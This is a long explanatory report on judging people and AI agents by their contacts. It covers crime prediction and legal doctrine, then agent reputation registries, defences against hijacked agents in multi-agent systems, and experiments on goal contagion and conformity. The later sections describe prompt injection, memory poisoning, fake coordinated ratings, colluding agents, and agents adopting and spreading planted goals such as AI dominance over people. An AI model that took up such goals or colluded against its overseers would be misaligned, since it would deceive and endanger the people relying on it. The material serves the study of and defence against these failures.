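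Outreach workers also tried to judge who would benefit, and often passed over men who did not seem ready to change. They were only partly successful, since violence fell only among the men they referred who also had high predicted risks. This suggests that the algorithm and the outreach workers were more useful together than either was alone, but the analysis was exploratory and another trial would need to confirm the result. The trial also did not compare versions of the algorithm with and without peer features, so it can't show whether records of the men's contacts helped to identify them.

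## Can a person's contacts justify action against that person?

In Chicago, a man with a high score could get a job offer from READI or, under the police programme, face harsher charges if officers arrested him again. Whether an accurate forecast justifies either action depends partly on what that action does to the people the forecast is wrong about.

Suppose an action does an amount of good *b* for each person the forecast is right about and an amount of harm *c* to each person it is wrong about. If the forecast is right about a share *p* of the people it flags, acting on all of them does more good than harm when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or

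*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Of the 500 people whom Heller and colleagues' model ranked highest, 16.6% became shooting victims. If a visit from an outreach worker does 20 times as much good for a man in danger as harm to a man who isn't, visits do more good than harm on average when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%, so the worker should visit all 500. If a forecast of offending were right equally often, and punishing an innocent person did ten times as much harm as punishing a guilty one did good, the threshold for punishment would be 10/11, or about 91%, far above 16.6%.

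By this reasoning, though, a group rate above 91% would justify punishing everyone in the group, a conclusion many lawyers and philosophers reject.

### A 99% chance of guilt

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a standard example in which a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. John attended, and nobody knows whether he paid. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, yet convicting him on that figure alone seems wrong, even though courts convict people on the testimony of witnesses who are less than 99% reliable.

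Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people find the evidence in such cases inadequate because it has no causal connection to the act. John's climbing the fence would explain a guard's memory of it, and a plan he had told a friend about would explain the climbing. But the behaviour of the other gatecrashers neither explains John's nor results from it. A jury that convicts him on the evidence of their behaviour could be right only by luck, and Thomson is sympathetic to the view that this makes the conviction unjust.

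Thomson accepts that statistics can be individualised evidence. For example, if the racial make-up of a company's workforce is very different from that of the local population, the difference can be individualised evidence that the company rejected an applicant because of race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection.

Enoch and colleagues instead consider what would have happened if John had bought a ticket. The guard would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, so a court that relied on the guard's report would probably not have convicted him. The 99% figure would have been practically the same, so a court that relied on it would still have convicted him. Enoch and colleagues call a finding "sensitive" if the court would probably not have made it had it been false.

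But Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should accept more mistakes for the sake of sensitivity. They imagine choosing between two legal systems for one's children, one with better-grounded verdicts and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They object to statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. If John expects the court to convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, the law gives him almost no reason to buy one.

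The incentive argument is weaker when a person can produce other evidence, and Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that John might keep his ticket as proof. It also applies less to crimes that won't happen unless this particular person commits them, because if he doesn't, there is no crime that anyone could use statistics to blame on him.

### Is all evidence statistical in the end?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that the contrast between statistical and individualised evidence is mostly an illusion. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) quotes his remark that what looks like individualised analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". The guard's testimony has value only because people are generally fairly good at recognising someone, remembering what they saw and reporting it accurately.

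Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, uses this reply to defend algorithms in court. A judge who keeps someone in jail before trial because of their unemployment and drug use is generalising as much as an algorithm would, and the judge's generalisations may rest only on personal experience. Chiao also objects to Thomson's causal account, because a person's conduct does affect the statistics. If John had bought a ticket, 989 people would have sneaked in instead of 990. But the figure would fall only from 99% to 98.9%, which wouldn't change anyone's verdict, so the objection barely weakens the sensitivity test.

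Thomson can accept that confidence in a causal claim ultimately rests on statistics. Schauer shows that individualised evidence depends on generalisations, but generalisations differ in what they connect. One about how well guards recognise people connects John's act to the guard's report, while one about how many people sneaked in connects John only to the rest of the crowd.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, also grant that all evidence involves generalisation. They argue that a profile, such as having a burglary record, can support the claim that someone committed some burglary at some time, but not that they committed this one. Their example has four equally common kinds of burglary, in which 40%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the burglars have earlier convictions. The average is 74%, but if this burglary took place in a wealthy area during the day,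 the right figure is 40%. They argue that we can't tell how strong the profile is as evidence unless we know how typical the crime is.

This shows that an average can mislead, but the profile is still useful. In the same example, people with earlier convictions make up 1% of the population but still 40% of such burglars. However, a city of 100,000 people would have 1,000 people with a conviction, and if they are equally likely suspects, each has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of being the burglar. The profile can reasonably guide whose alibi to check first, but it is far too weak to justify blaming anyone.

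### When a tie is evidence of a plan

Ties to a known offender narrow the list of suspects much more. Suppose police catch Carl robbing a warehouse, but an accomplice gets away. Carl now has ten recorded contacts, including Dina. If accomplices come from a robber's recorded contacts 80% of the time and all ten are equally likely, there is an 8% chance that Dina was the accomplice. That is a good reason to ask her where she was. But if the police arrested all ten, at least nine of the arrests would be mistakes.

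Then phone records show that Carl and Dina spoke three times in the hour before the robbery. Suppose investigators find calls like these for 60% of accomplices and 1% of innocent contacts. The odds that Dina was involved rise from 8:92 to about 5.2:1 (8/92 × 60), or an 84% chance.

Both steps use statistics, as Schauer would expect. But the calls are something Dina did that evening, and they probably would not have happened if she had no part in the robbery. Her old shoplifting arrest with Carl would be on record whether or not she took part, and it suggests only that she knows Carl and may resemble him. Dina can also explain the calls (perhaps Carl kept asking her for a lift). She can answer the arrest only by pointing out that it has nothing to do with the warehouse.

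A tie can also supply a motive. Di Bello and colleagues note that a motive exists before the crime, as a profile does, but can still be specific to the case. If a man shoots Carl and is himself shot a week later, Amir's friendship with Carl is relevant specifically to the second shooting. Everyone else who cared about Carl would have the same possible motive, though, so the friendship can justify investigating Amir but can't establish that he did it.

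Most peer features leave out the details that could turn a tie into evidence of a plan. A count of Dina's contacts who have robbery convictions is the same whether she spoke to Carl just before the robbery or hasn't seen him for two years.

### What each use has to show

The table lists four things an agency might do with information about contacts.

| Use | What the agency has to show | What contacts' records can contribute |
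| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer help or make a routine check | The predicted risk is calibrated, and mistakes cost little | A better prediction, especially when the person's own record is short |
| Cut a tie to stop spread | The contact's state or act changes the individual's | A pattern that contagion might explain |
| Choose whom to treat | The treatment helps these people more than it would help others | A possible sign of who will benefit, which a trial would have to test |
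| Impose a penalty | The individual committed the act | Evidence of a shared plan, if the exchange was part of it |

**Help and routine checks** are most like taking an umbrella, since it doesn't matter why the forecast works. Enoch and colleagues suggest that statistical evidence may not seem suspicious when people use it to allocate resources or take precautions. Di Bello and colleagues contrast a pedestrian who takes the precaution of being more alert in a high-crime area with a robbery victim who accuses a bystander of that particular robbery because of his ethnicity, but they leave open whether either is morally justified.

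Calibration matters because the threshold for action applies to the real rate. The scores on Chicago's first list were probably much too high, so anyone who believed them could have justified far more drastic measures than the real risk warranted.

Checks that are each a minor nuisance can also add up. If each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, someone checked every week has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). Contacts change slowly, so the same people keep getting checked. The agency therefore has to count the burden of everything that follows from the score, including more checks if the findings feed into the next score.

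Keeping Amir away from Carl to stop violence from spreading makes sense only if violence does spread between them, which a correlation can't establish. When the danger is great, it's fair to argue for a short separation before there is proof, since people could die during the wait and doctors isolate patients before test results arrive. But doctors usually know how the infection spreads and roughly how often, and nobody has a comparable estimate for shootings.

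Separating Amir from Carl can protect Amir even without contagion, for example if Carl's enemies are likely to fire into a crowd. An agency that wants to separate people for this reason needs to know the effect of separation itself, including any benefits lost, since Amir may be the friend who talks Carl out of revenge.

When a programme has too few places for everyone, they should go to the people it will help most, who may not be the people at highest risk. But benefit is usually much harder to predict than risk, so it is reasonable to choose people by risk until a trial shows who benefits most.

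Suppose a programme has one place and would help Amir and Carl equally, but Carl has ten contacts and Amir has two. Giving the place to Carl is better if protecting him also protects the people around him. This reasoning again assumes contagion, so an agency can't avoid the identification problem by calling the programme a treatment.

Courts already lock people up on the basis of forecasts when they refuse bail, which seems to count against requiring evidence of a person's own conduct before penalising them. But a bail hearing follows an arrest or a charge for something the person allegedly did, whereas a penalty based only on contacts could fall on someone whom nobody has accused of anything. Di Bello and colleagues conjecture that profiles are less controversial in bail decisions because the judge is assessing the risk of any future offence, not responsibility for a particular past one.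 This is a weaker reply, because the person is still locked up.

People choose some of their ties but not others, so keeping bad company is not always a kind of conduct. Amir may have chosen Carl as a friend, but nobody chooses a brother, and Amir didn't choose for someone to shoot Carl. Di Bello and O'Neil draw a similar distinction in *Profile Evidence*, where they observe that people with an earlier burglary conviction fit that profile because of a choice, unlike those who fit a profile because of their ethnicity or a bad environment. A legislature can make it a crime to join a particular organisation, but then joining is the offence, and the court needs evidence that the accused joined.

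### What the law requires

The best-known American ruling on searching people because they are near a suspect is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender, who had reportedly said he would have heroin for sale. An officer also patted down the 9 to 13 customers and found six packets of heroin in the pocket of Ventura Ybarra, who was standing by a pinball machine.

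The U.S. Supreme Court held that the search was unconstitutional. The justices wrote that "mere propinquity to others independently suspected of criminal activity" does not, "without more", give probable cause to search someone. Probable cause has to be "particularized with respect to that person". Ybarra did have heroin, but finding it did not make the search lawful, because the officer had no reason beforehand to suspect him in particular.

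Illinois had also asked for a weaker standard that would let police search people in a small place if they reasonably believed those people were connected with drug trafficking. The justices refused, relying on an earlier case in which police had searched a passenger because he was in a suspect's car.

The words "without more" allow for evidence of a shared plan. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the same court upheld the arrest of a passenger after police found cocaine in the car and none of the three men inside admitted it was his. The court thought it reasonable to infer that the three were in a common enterprise, an inference it had not made about the customers in a public tavern.

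Phone data lets police look for everyone near a crime at once. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. Google eventually identified three users, and prosecutors charged one of them, Okello Chatrie. The justices ruled that obtaining his location data was a search. They left a lower court to decide whether each step of the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid warrant of this kind.

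These cases restrict searches and arrests, but they don't directly stop a police department from calculating a score from records it already has. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The law firm Freshfields describes the ban's aim as judging people on their actual behaviour.

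According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban takes its definition of profiling from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. That definition covers the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The data does not have to be about that person, so a score for Amir based only on his contacts' records would probably count as profiling.

The Act makes an exception for AI systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The exception might cover a system that helped a detective sort through the calls between Carl and Dina, but it would not cover one that used contacts alone to rank residents by their chance of committing a robbery.

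The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that this ban on predicting crime is only partial. The word "solely" and the focus on the risk of offending both narrow it. The first version of Chicago's list estimated only the risk of being killed, so the ban would probably not have covered it, even though some officers used the list to look for suspects.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had yet announced an enforcement action. It therefore remained largely untested how much other evidence a system must use before it no longer relies "solely" on profiling.

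### Contesting a score made from other people's records

If Amir's score counts another man's arrest as his own, he can ask the police to correct the mistake. An error about one of his contacts is harder to find, because he would have to know which people the score counted and what their private records contained. Dina's only contact in the original network is Carl, so even telling her what share of her contacts have a gunshot wound would reveal whether he has one. An independent reviewer could check the records without showing them to her, but would have to rely on the agency's files or ask Carl.

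Often there is no error to correct. Amir and Carl were arrested together, someone did shoot Carl, and people with such contacts are at higher risk. Amir can only offer better information about himself, and it may not be enough. In the two-type population, someone with ten quiet periods still has a risk of 8.7% if their contact was affected and 5.9% if not, a difference that comes entirely from what happened to somebody else.

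This puts Amir in a position like John's at the stadium, except that Amir can drop the contact. If Carl is dangerous, that may be a good idea. But the score would give the same incentive to Carl's brother and to an outreach worker whose job is to spend time with people who have been shot.

The safeguards a person needs depend on what the agency does with the score. Someone offered a job can turn it down. Someone who faces repeated checks needs a way to correct mistaken ties and have old ones expire. Someone facing a penalty needs to be told what he is accused of doing, even if his file is completely accurate, so that he can respond with an alibi or an innocent reason for the phone calls.

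## How are AI agents and users judged by their interaction partners?

An AI agent that wants to hire another agent, say to translate a contract, often knows nothing about the candidate. It can look up how earlier clients rated the candidate, and an operator can also check which agents the candidate has exchanged messages with. A rating describes something the candidate did, provided the client really dealt with it, while a message log shows only that two agents were in contact.

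Until recently, there were few such judgments to look up. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) list trust and reputation among the ideas that researchers had developed for older multi-agent systems but that agents built on language models lacked. Since then, one public rating system has gone into use, but most other work is still at the stage of proposals, prototypes and laboratory tests.

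### How partners' ratings become a score

The simplest score is the average of all ratings, but it counts a stranger's rating as much as a reliable client's. In 2003, Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks that weights each rating by the rater's own score.

Each agent *i* counts its satisfactory dealings with agent *j* and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. Negative totals become zero. Dividing by the sum of *i*'s totals gives *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. The scores *t* then change in rounds:

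*t*ⱼ(new) = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ(old) + *a* × *p*ⱼ.

The designers choose in advance which agents to trust. Those agents share the starting trust *p*, and *a* sets how much it counts.

Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C. The designers trust only A, and *a* is 0.2. A has had three good dealings with B and one with C, so it gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C. B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C gives all of its trust to B. If every agent starts with a score of 1/3, B's score after one round is 0.8 × (0.75 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3) = 0.467.

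| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.200 |
| After two rounds | 0.387 | 0.360 | 0.253 |
| Where the scores settle | 0.362 | 0.404 | 0.234 |

If B now gives all its trust to A, C's score falls to 0.102. B's score also falls slightly, to 0.388, even though nobody has changed their opinion of B, because C is B's biggest supporter and C's opinion now counts for less.

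These scores rank agents but don't estimate risk, so 0.404 is not the chance that B will do good work. An agent that nobody has dealt with and one that cheats everybody can both score zero.

### A public registry of ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. It defines separate registries for agents' identities, clients' ratings and independent checks of agents' work. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026.

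A rating consists of a number and up to two short labels, such as "uptime". Anyone except the agent's owner and its authorised operators can submit one. The registry returns a plain average of the ratings from whichever reviewers the enquirer selects, and doesn't use anything like EigenTrust.

The main evidence on how this works in practice is *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits that registry for much the same reason.

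| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment and no link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

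Reviewers don't have to prove that they dealt with an agent, so a missing proof doesn't mean that no dealing took place. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually accept, and only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have paid from a different address or used a free service, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 94%.

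Even honest ratings would be hard to average, because the standard sets no common scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" apparently scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. A 4 out of 5 and an 86 out of 100 are both good ratings, but their average is 45. On Base, 730 "ratings" were revenue figures. When agents were registered on more than one blockchain, their scores on different blockchains were not significantly correlated, which suggests that the scores don't describe the agents well.

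### Reviewers with the same funder

A new blockchain address needs money for transaction fees before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues looked up which address first sent money to each reviewer, then which address first funded that one, and so on. They flagged two reviewers as part of a possible coordinated campaign if the same address had funded both, directly or through other addresses.

A shared funder suggests common ownership but doesn't prove it. A company might fund addresses for several employees, and an exchange that pays its customers from one address would be the first funder of thousands of strangers. The researchers removed some of these cases by excluding funders that were themselves programs on the blockchain.

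In the largest groups, reviewers worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which is good evidence of automated rating. The evidence is much weaker for two reviewers who share a funder and have each rated one agent. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as the share of reviewers who may not be independent than as the share who cheated.

Flagged ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Among agents that kept some ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An agent doesn't choose its reviewers, and a rival can rate it as easily as its owner's friends can. Removing suspect ratings should therefore give the agent the same standing as an unknown agent, without counting against it.

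### Proposals for better reputation systems

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for agents that pass tasks to one another. It defines reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a particular task. The history could be a ledger of completed tasks, a collection of signed credentials from other agents, or a record of how clearly and safely the agent worked. Agents with a good reputation would get more freedom and less supervision.

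One part of the framework lets a problem with one agent affect others directly. Suppose agent A hires B to plan a trip, and B hires C to book the hotel and gives it limited use of A's payment account. If B's reputation suddenly drops, the system would cancel active permissions all along the chain, and C would lose access to the account. The system can do this without judging C, because C's permission came from B. Lowering C's own score because B had hired it would mean judging C by its client. To avoid a similar unfairness, Tomašev and colleagues want audits to distinguish an agent's own failures from harmful instructions it received from a client.

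*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate reputation record for each type of work. In its example, agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, measured by automated tests. Agent β has completed only 50, but it has also completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, judged by expert reviewers. For a new security audit, the system would ignore the debugging records and prefer β. It would also give more weight to an expert's review than to an automated check. The paper leaves open how much more, and it does not test the framework.

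Both proposals try to make ratings more like a record of the agent's own work, with evidence that the work took place and that somebody checked it. AgentValve instead limits how much a client can lose. Each tie in its trust network has a capacity, set as an amount of money. A payment can go through only if the ties between the two agents have enough unused capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the client gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases the capacity, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

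Suppose honest agents have two ties to a dishonest agent B, each worth 10. B can create thousands of fake agents that trust each other with 1,000 apiece, but the honest agents can never have more than 20 in payments at risk, because every payment to B or its fakes must cross one of those two ties. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind and built a prototype. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, the payments at risk stayed within the bound. Like a spending limit, the method is useful even when nobody can forecast what B will do. But somebody still has to decide whom to trust at the start, as with EigenTrust.

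### Finding the attacker in a group of agents

Ratings are meant for agents that belong to different owners. A company may instead run a group of agents that solve a task together by exchanging messages. An attacker who takes control of one agent can use its messages to mislead the others. Since 2025, researchers have tried to find hijacked agents with graph neural networks, programs that learn from both the nodes of a network and the ties between them.

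*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as node classification. The nodes are agents, the ties are messages from one agent to another, and the labels mark whether each agent is under attack. The researchers know the labels because they planted the attackers.

After each round of conversation, the system turns every agent's messages into a list of numbers, *h*, and the messages along each tie into another list, *e*. It then updates each agent's list using those of the agents that sent it messages:

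*h*ᵢ(new) = COMB(*h*ᵢ(old), AGGR{ψ(*h*ⱼ(old), *e*ᵢⱼ)}).

Here ψ combines what is known about a sender *j* with what it sent, AGGR pools the results from all senders, and COMB merges the pooled result with what is known about agent *i*. After a few updates, the system converts each list into a probability that the agent is under attack. It then cuts the outgoing ties of the agents it flags, so they can still receive messages but not send them.

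In a simplified version, each agent has one suspicion score, and each update averages that score with the score of the agent that sends it messages. A sends messages to B, and B sends messages to C. A starts at 0.9 and the others at 0.1. After one update, B is at 0.5. After two, B is at 0.7 and C is at 0.3, although A has never sent C a message. A real network learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each neighbour's score, and may learn to give it very little.

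The tests are mostly encouraging. In one, agents running on GPT-4o-mini passed messages along a chain while answering common-sense questions. The share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers rose from 29.1% to 45.9% over three rounds without protection, but ended at 27.5% with it. The researchers trained the system on groups of eight agents, but it also worked in much larger groups. With 65 agents, the share after three rounds was 11.5%, compared with 50.8% without protection. Because the researchers planted the attackers and removed the ties between agents themselves, these experiments are good evidence that errors spread along the ties.

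But when attackers misused the agents' tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger share of agents misbehaved with the defence than without it in all four network layouts, for example 29.2% against 20.8% in the chain. Wang and colleagues also report that the system recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in a role-playing setup, but an operator can't tell from that figure how many honest agents the system would cut off.

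*BlindGuard* (2025) proposes a detector that does not need labelled examples of attackers, which operators rarely have. It compares each agent's behaviour with that of its neighbours and of the whole group, and flags agents that look unusual. But an unusual agent is not necessarily harmful. If most of the group has been misled, the agent that still gives the right answer may look unusual.

Other systems look at the ties themselves. *SentinelAgent* (2025) searches for anomalies in single agents, ties and whole paths, partly to catch agents that collude. *GroupGuard* (2026) focuses on organised groups of attackers. If three agents coordinate a false answer, their coordination is the misconduct, and the messages arranging it are evidence of it, much like Carl and Dina's phone calls before the robbery. In G-Safeguard, by contrast, a tie means only that one agent sent another a message, and any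 evidence of wrongdoing has to come from the message's content.

### "Guilt by association"

An honest agent that believes an attacker's message may repeat it to others. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents infected. The system replaces an attacker with a copy of an agent that looks benign, but it keeps an infected agent in place and uses a language model to remove the harmful content from its replies.

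To find infected agents, the system relies on what the paper openly calls a "guilt by association" principle. Zhou and colleagues reason that an agent can be infected only if at least one neighbour is an attacker or infected, so agents with such a neighbour have a higher chance of infection than agents in general. They build this into training with a penalty:

penalty = *P*(infected) × (1 − highest *P*(attacker) among neighbours)² × (1 − highest *P*(infected) among neighbours)².

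Suppose the detector gives an agent an 80% chance of infection. If the highest chance that any neighbour is an attacker is 10%, and the highest chance that any neighbour is infected is also 10%, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.9² × 0.9² = 0.52. If one neighbour instead has a 90% chance of being an attacker, the penalty falls to 0.006. The detector therefore learns to give an agent a high chance of infection mainly when it also gives a neighbour a high chance of being an attacker or infected.

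The tests went well. This table gives the share of agents running on GPT-4o-mini that misbehaved or answered wrongly after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims in instructions, with common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misuse of tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False entries in memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

The principle is weaker than it sounds because its proof assumes that an infected agent's failure came from a neighbour. That is reasonable in an experiment with planted attackers but less so elsewhere. Under the formal definition, a non-attacker is infected if it resisted the attack at first and later failed the test, which could include an agent that made a mistake in a later round. When the system finds an apparently infected agent with no suspicious neighbours, it either clears the agent or relabels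 its neighbours as attackers or infected. If the agent failed on its own, relabelling would wrongly blame a neighbour.

Knowing that an attacker's contacts are more likely than average to be attackers may also be of little use. If all the agents in a group with an attacker exchange messages with each other, every honest agent is in contact with an attacker, so that contact doesn't single anyone out.

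*PropGuard* (2026) uses network-based risk scores only as a starting point. In its worked example, three of eight agents are attackers, and a graph neural network gives them a risk score of 1.0 in every round. The five honest agents start at 0, but by the third round the four with published ranges score between 0.62 and 0.93 because the attackers have influenced them. Removing every agent above 0.5 would remove honest ones too. *PropGuard* instead has one language model read the messages around the most suspicious agents and another trace harmful messages back to their origin. This identifies all three attackers without blaming any honest agents. One example isn't enough to tell how often the method works, but it is sensible to use the network to narrow the search and then judge agents by what they wrote.

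### Faults that nobody planted

Agents also fail without an attacker. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents puzzles modelled on an escape room, in which a program has the correct result of every step and can label each mistake automatically. They recorded 5,200 runs with five language models and tested 25 detection methods, some of them graph-based.

An agent's early mistake, such as misreading a clue, often caused failures in later steps, and these mostly surfaced in the final step. The detectors depended heavily on labelled examples, and the mistakes that caused others were among the hardest to find. A system that detects spreading failures may therefore still struggle to identify where they began, which matters when an operator is deciding which agent to blame.

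Another benchmark, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the links in a network help tell failed runs from successful ones, beyond what simpler information provides. The nodes are steps in a run, not agents, and a link means that one step depends on another. Accuracy is how often a method ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance.

On 376 runs of software tasks, adding features of the ties raised this figure by 0.147 over a comparison model that used run size linearly. The gain vanished (−0.005) when the comparison model could use size more flexibly. Longer runs have more steps and therefore more ties, so the ties were apparently a proxy for size. Similarly, in Chicago, people with long arrest records had more recorded contacts. But on 660 customer service runs, a gain of about 0.045 remained with either comparison model, so the ties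 may sometimes add a little information.

### When several accounts have one owner

Tracing reviewers to a common funder is a method that also applies to human users of AI services. A company that bans a user may want to find that person's other accounts. This differs from judging users by their contacts, because if two accounts have the same owner, both records are that owner's own.

The links that a company might use vary in how directly they point to a common owner.

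| Link between two accounts | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same payment card | Common ownership | A parent or employer pays for several people |
| Same internet address | Common ownership, but weakly | A university or office shares one connection |
| Requests that start and stop together | One operator, or coordination | Both users run the same scheduling software |
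| The same unusual text | One author, or coordination | Both users copied a public template |
| Messages or shared files | Contact | The users work together |

Suppose a university student who was banned for writing scam messages opens four new accounts. Her old payment card is used by those four accounts and her brother's, so banning every account with that card would be right four times out of five. The university's internet address is used by 2,000 accounts, including her four, so banning every account at that address would be right once in 500 times. If six of those 2,000 accounts have also sent the same long scam template, and four of the six are hers, banning the accounts that share both the address and the template would be right two times out of three.

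The template helps identify the owner, but sending it may also break the rules, so the company could act against all six accounts for what they sent, whoever owns them. Sharing a card with someone who broke the rules is not enough reason to close the brother's account, so the company would first need to look at what he has done with it.

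## Does the confounding problem carry over to AI agents?

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, exchange messages every day, and both leak a password in the same week. Their operator has the same problem as Ian's parents. B may have sent A a message or a file that led A to leak, which is contagion. Or both may run on the same base model (the language model underneath an agent), and that model may be prone to leaking passwords. This is homophily if the agents are in contact because one company built both on that model. Or both may have opened a web page where an attacker had planted instructions, which is a shared environment.

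| Explanation | Why both agents leaked | What would have stopped A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contagion | B's message led A to leak | Blocking B's message |
| Homophily | Both run on a careless model, which is also why they are in contact | Changing A's model or instructions |
| Shared environment | Both read the same planted page | Blocking the page |

Agents can also share a developer, an operator or a task. Agents that reset customers' passwords have reason to message each other, and they have more chances to leak a password than agents that book flights.

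*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) surveys how databases, tools and stored memories can corrupt agents. An attacker who plants false information in a database can mislead every agent that looks things up there. Some planted records do nothing until a later request triggers them. Agents that picked up the same record on the same day could therefore fail weeks apart, making it look as if the failure had spread from one agent to the next.

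Shalizi and Thomas's proof depends only on which variables affect which, so it applies to agents as much as to people. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of an online forum for agents, cites it. But researchers can do far more about the problem with agents, because they can choose an agent's partners and can often look up a trait that would stay hidden in a person.

### Goals that spread from agent to agent

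In the clearest experiments on contagion, the researchers decide which agent goes wrong first. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an unrelated goal and the aim of spreading it. Some goals were harmless, such as protecting whales, and others were harmful, such as AI dominance over people. The first agent could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns, and then a language model read the notes the agents had kept for themselves. An agent counted as converted only if its notes clearly argued for the goal.

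Some groups of coding agents dropped their coding and took up the new goal, filling their notes with plans for whale conservation. Coding agents don't normally do this, so contagion is the only plausible explanation.

How far a goal spread depended heavily on the base model. The goal of AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmful goals generally spread less than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely prevented it from adopting a goal from others. Few agents adopted the goal when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass it on.

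In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each session, so a goal could survive only in their files. Some goals lasted through ten meetings. Others became milder, but agents kept passing on the milder version. A goal keeps spreading if each agent with the goal converts more than one other agent on average. If each meeting has a 10% chance of success, an agent with the goal has to meet more than ten others.

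These experiments are good evidence that goals can spread this way, but not that they often do, because Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite the goals over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

### Agreeing with a wrong majority

An agent can also pick up a mistake from its partners without adopting any new goal. Several research groups have adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people heard others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model first answers a question alone, then answers it again after reading that several other models all chose a different answer. Models that changed their answer mostly switched to the group's, so the group influenced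 which answer they chose and did not just make them less sure.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports 197,976 trials in which models chose between words. On average, the shift towards the peers' choice grew as the number of peers rose from one to five, then changed by less than 3 percentage points between five and ten. With ten peers, the shift reached 30 points for some alternatives that the researchers classed as near and 24 points for some classed as medium, but was about zero for those classed as far.

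In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), conformity rose most when the majority grew from five of six peers to all six, possibly because that step also removed the last dissenter.

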